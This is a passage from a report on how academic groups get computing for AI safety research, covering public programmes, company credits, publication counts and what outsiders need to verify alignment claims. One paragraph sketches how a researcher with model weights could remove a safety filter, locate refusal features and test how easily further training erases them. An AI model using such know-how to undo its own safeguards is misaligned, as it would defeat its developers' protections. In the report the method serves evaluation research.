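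Hao and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link when they measured total computing speed instead of the number of GPUs. Even so, accepted and rejected papers at the ICLR conference used very similar amounts of hardware.

These comparisons cover only finished papers, and the citation study only accepted ones, so they can't show how many good projects never began. Adjusting for topic also hides one way a shortage could do harm. If groups without GPUs move from training methods to cheaper subjects, the analysis compares them with others in those subjects and finds little disadvantage. Citations are also a poor guide to safety research, since a result that prevents one serious fault in a widely used model may matter more than a popular benchmark. The data do suggest that spreading extra GPUs evenly over all academic groups would change the average paper very little. The better argument for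 subsidies is that some experiments are impossible without them.

### Public money: NAIRR, OMAI and the Alignment Project

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government attempt to share computing with researchers who lack it. Early proposals put its cost at $2.25 billion. So far it has run as a pilot, in which researchers and teachers apply for time on public supercomputers or for resources contributed by companies. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run a permanent version. The award is under 2 per cent of the cost originally proposed, but it covers only operations,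 not the whole resource.

The figure of 900 is the number of awards, and doesn't show how much computing each team received, what the teams discovered or how many of them worked on alignment. Open applications also may not reach the universities with the least computing. On the NSF's older shared computers, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive American category, made up about 71 per cent of users from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. Researchers at these universities have staff to help with proposals and colleagues who have applied before. Allen and Taufer call time the scarce resource, and a proposal takes time whether or not it succeeds. The NSF's success rate for grants fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year, so more of that time now goes to proposals that fail.

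Through Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), the NSF is paying one nonprofit, Ai2, to build models that many research groups can use, instead of dividing computing among them. The NSF and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million in August 2025, including $77 million from Nvidia, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). The universities of Washington, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Hawai'i at Hilo are partners. The project's cluster of Nvidia B300 chips began operating in May 2026.

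The main condition is that Ai2 must develop fully open models, so that outsiders can inspect the data and intermediate versions as well as use the final model. Ai2 argues that this makes each GPU-hour more valuable, since other groups can learn from experiments that a company would keep to itself. The argument is sound for research on how models work, provided that other groups do use the material. Openness is less helpful to a group that wants to train its own model, because the group still needs GPUs.

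The project's website, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, lists as results Olmo 3, the Molmo 2 vision models, a family of coding agents and the first DR Tulu research agent. The list doesn't show what the grant made possible, because Ai2 released Olmo 3 three months after the award and six months before the new cluster started work, and the website dates another item to July 2025, a month before the award. At $16.7 million of computing per generation, $152 million would pay for the computing for nine models like Olmo 3. With staff included, at the rough total of $25 million estimated earlier, it would pay for six. Ai2 also has to fund vision, agents and scientific uses from the same money. Nvidia is supporting a project that runs on Nvidia chips.

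The UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched a more specialised programme, the Alignment Project, in 2025. It has about £15 million for alignment research and offers grants together with cloud computing. That is roughly $20 million, a little more than the cost of the computing for Olmo 3, and would cover wages for about a hundred projects like the emergent misalignment research, estimated earlier at $200,000. The Georgetown respondents would mostly have spent extra money on people, so a fund that pays for salaries as well as computing probably suits small alignment teams better than one that provides only GPUs.

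### Credits from the laboratories

Companies also offer help, usually as free seats (user accounts) or as credits that researchers can spend on the company's models. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten schemes open to academics on 19 September 2026, six of them run by frontier laboratories. OpenAI has one scheme for credits and another for ChatGPT seats. Anthropic gives credits to outside researchers and scientific projects, and has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. The companies describe these schemes in seats and credits, so their total dollar value is hard to establish.

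Nine of the ten schemes gave explicit conditions for who can apply, and five excluded certain kinds of institution altogether. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements in the application rules but found only three across all ten schemes. However, six schemes did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about use or results beyond the number of awards.

The larger obstacle may be the researcher's own university. Lavinda received a workspace with 25 seats for her scientific team at an American university. The university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked for permission to use the seats with public scientific data only. She received a ticket but still had no substantive reply 18 days later. The company could count the 25 seats as awarded, although the team did not have permission to use them.

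This is one researcher's experience at one university, over less than three weeks, and she doesn't claim that the university refused. She also found that eight or nine of the ten schemes did not clearly describe how a recipient could start using an award without further action by the institution. That count includes unclear cases, and the two rounds of coding, both done with the help of a language model, agreed only modestly on this question. The problem is still plausible, and it would most affect universities without a legal or procurement office used to such requests. A company could easily measure it by reporting how many awards led to any use and how long the first use took.

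Credits may also influence which models researchers study. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) linked the funding acknowledgements in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 to the AI models those papers cited or used. About 82 per cent of papers with no identified funding involved an open-weight model. With other factors held constant, papers that acknowledged cloud or API credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to involve one, and papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely.

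One explanation is that hardware lets researchers run any model they choose, while credits work only on the issuing company's platform. This is almost true by definition for API credits, but researchers can use general cloud credits to rent GPUs and run open models, and the study puts both kinds of credit in one category. Causation could also run the other way, since researchers who want to study GPT models have good reason to apply to OpenAI for credits.

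The size of the difference is also uncertain. Credit recipients tended to use larger models, and adjusting for model size halves the difference to 1.9 points. Among the 61,689 papers with complete information on the authors' countries, it shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan describe the result only as an association. On this evidence, credits have not yet moved much of science towards closed models.

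The concern is more serious for alignment research than for most other fields. A chemist who uses a closed model to summarise papers loses little by not having its weights, but an alignment researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaves usually needs them. The company can also withdraw the model or end the credits, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Still, closed models are the ones most people use, and credits may be the only way for a small group to test them at scale. A sensible funder would support both kinds of access and would not treat $10,000 of credits as equivalent to $10,000 of GPU time.

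### Who publishes safety research

Universities publish a great deal of safety research despite their limited computing. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
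|---|---:|---:|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers, adjusted for shared authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations to all those papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Average citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The adjustment divides each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two authors from OpenAI and two from elsewhere counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Universities wrote about two thirds of the safety papers, but the companies' work attracts far more attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The companies' lead is probably even larger, because the data seem to leave out the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations.

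The sample behind these counts leaves out all other universities, as well as independent nonprofits such as Truthful AI. A language model sorted the papers, and the "safety and reliability" category covers much more than alignment. Citations partly reflect fame and access, since a paper about a model that millions of people use will attract readers whatever its quality.

Companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias now comes mainly from universities. Neither group pays much attention to what happens once the public is using a model. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers dealt with areas such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion or copyright.

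Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a narrower definition in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* and found far fewer papers. They identified 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 that presented technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Ten were about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. Only one involved deliberately creating a misaligned model to study, and none dealt with the risks of several AI systems interacting or with controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust.

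The 80 papers don't include unpublished work, which may be substantial. A company has reasons to keep a safety method private if it also improves the product, or if describing it would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore considered companies' incentives too. Human feedback makes a chatbot more useful, so companies will pay for research on it without encouragement. The researchers expected work on misaligned test models, interactions between systems and designs with built-in safety guarantees to progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported it.

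Emergent misalignment, which a small outside team discovered, is a good example of the first of those gaps. OpenAI's quick follow-up suggests that companies take up neglected subjects once someone shows they matter. A small group can have a large effect by being first, even if it can't afford the follow-up research.

### Has anyone checked?

Universities could also check what companies publish. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

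Ten papers can't establish much about a whole field. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval used in the study is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For ten papers this gives 3.84/13.84 = 27.8 per cent. More than a quarter of all alignment papers could therefore have independent verification, and finding none in a sample of ten would still not be surprising. If the planned study of at least 30 papers also found none, the limit would fall to about 11 per cent. Navaie coded the pilot alone, and it included only one paper on robustness and two on interpretability. He presents the pilot as indicative but also concludes from it that verification can't be common.

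The measure also penalises new papers, which can rarely cite a replication because nobody else has seen the result yet. The original paper on emergent misalignment would probably fail by this standard, although several groups later repeated or extended the experiment. A better test would search for later attempts to check papers that are two or three years old. The pilot shows that verification before publication is uncommon, which is a narrower and less damaging finding than a general lack of verification. Nine of the ten papers also discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties in substance, so researchers in the field are fairly open about the limits of their work even where nobody has checked their claims.

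### What each check requires

Money for computing solves only part of the verification problem, because some checks depend on things that a company doesn't release.

| Question | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model fail on prompts that outsiders write? | Paid or free queries |
| What happens inside the model when it fails, and does more training bring the fault back? | Weights |
| Which examples taught it the fault, and had it already seen the test questions? | Training data |
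| Would a different training method have prevented the fault? | Data, code, earlier versions of the model and enough GPUs |
| How often does it fail with real users? | Usage logs and incident reports |
| Did the company publish all its test results or only the good ones? | Internal test records |

Suppose a company states that its assistant complies with fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests. A student with API credits could test this claim by writing and sending 380 harmful prompts. If the assistant refused every one, the formula above would put the upper limit on its compliance rate at 1 per cent. The queries would cost a few dollars, and the student wouldn't need a GPU.

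The result would hold only for prompts like the student's. People who intend to misuse a model may write quite different ones, and only the company can see what they write. Strauss and colleagues report that outsiders can't normally obtain data such as user logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. The company may also have a filter in front of the model, in which case the student has tested the two together and can't tell whether the model itself would refuse.

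With the weights, the student could remove the filter, look for the internal features behind refusal and find out how easily further training destroys them. Four GPUs are enough for this on a small model. The student would have to search the training data to learn whether the model refuses because of its safety training or has merely memorised a public list of dangerous prompts. The student could do both kinds of work with Olmo 3, only the work on the weights with Llama 3.1, and neither with a closed model.

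Even the developer of a fully open model may have few records of how people use it, because anyone can download the model and run it privately. Companies with closed models have better evidence on this one subject. Strauss and colleagues propose that these companies share their usage logs in tiers, with limited samples for approved academics, fuller access for accredited auditors under confidentiality agreements, and legal powers for regulators to demand the rest. The technical cost should be modest, since companies already collect most of this data for their own monitoring. The legal cost could be much higher, because logs that help researchers identify harms could also help people sue over them. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for companies that share their data and for the researchers who study it.
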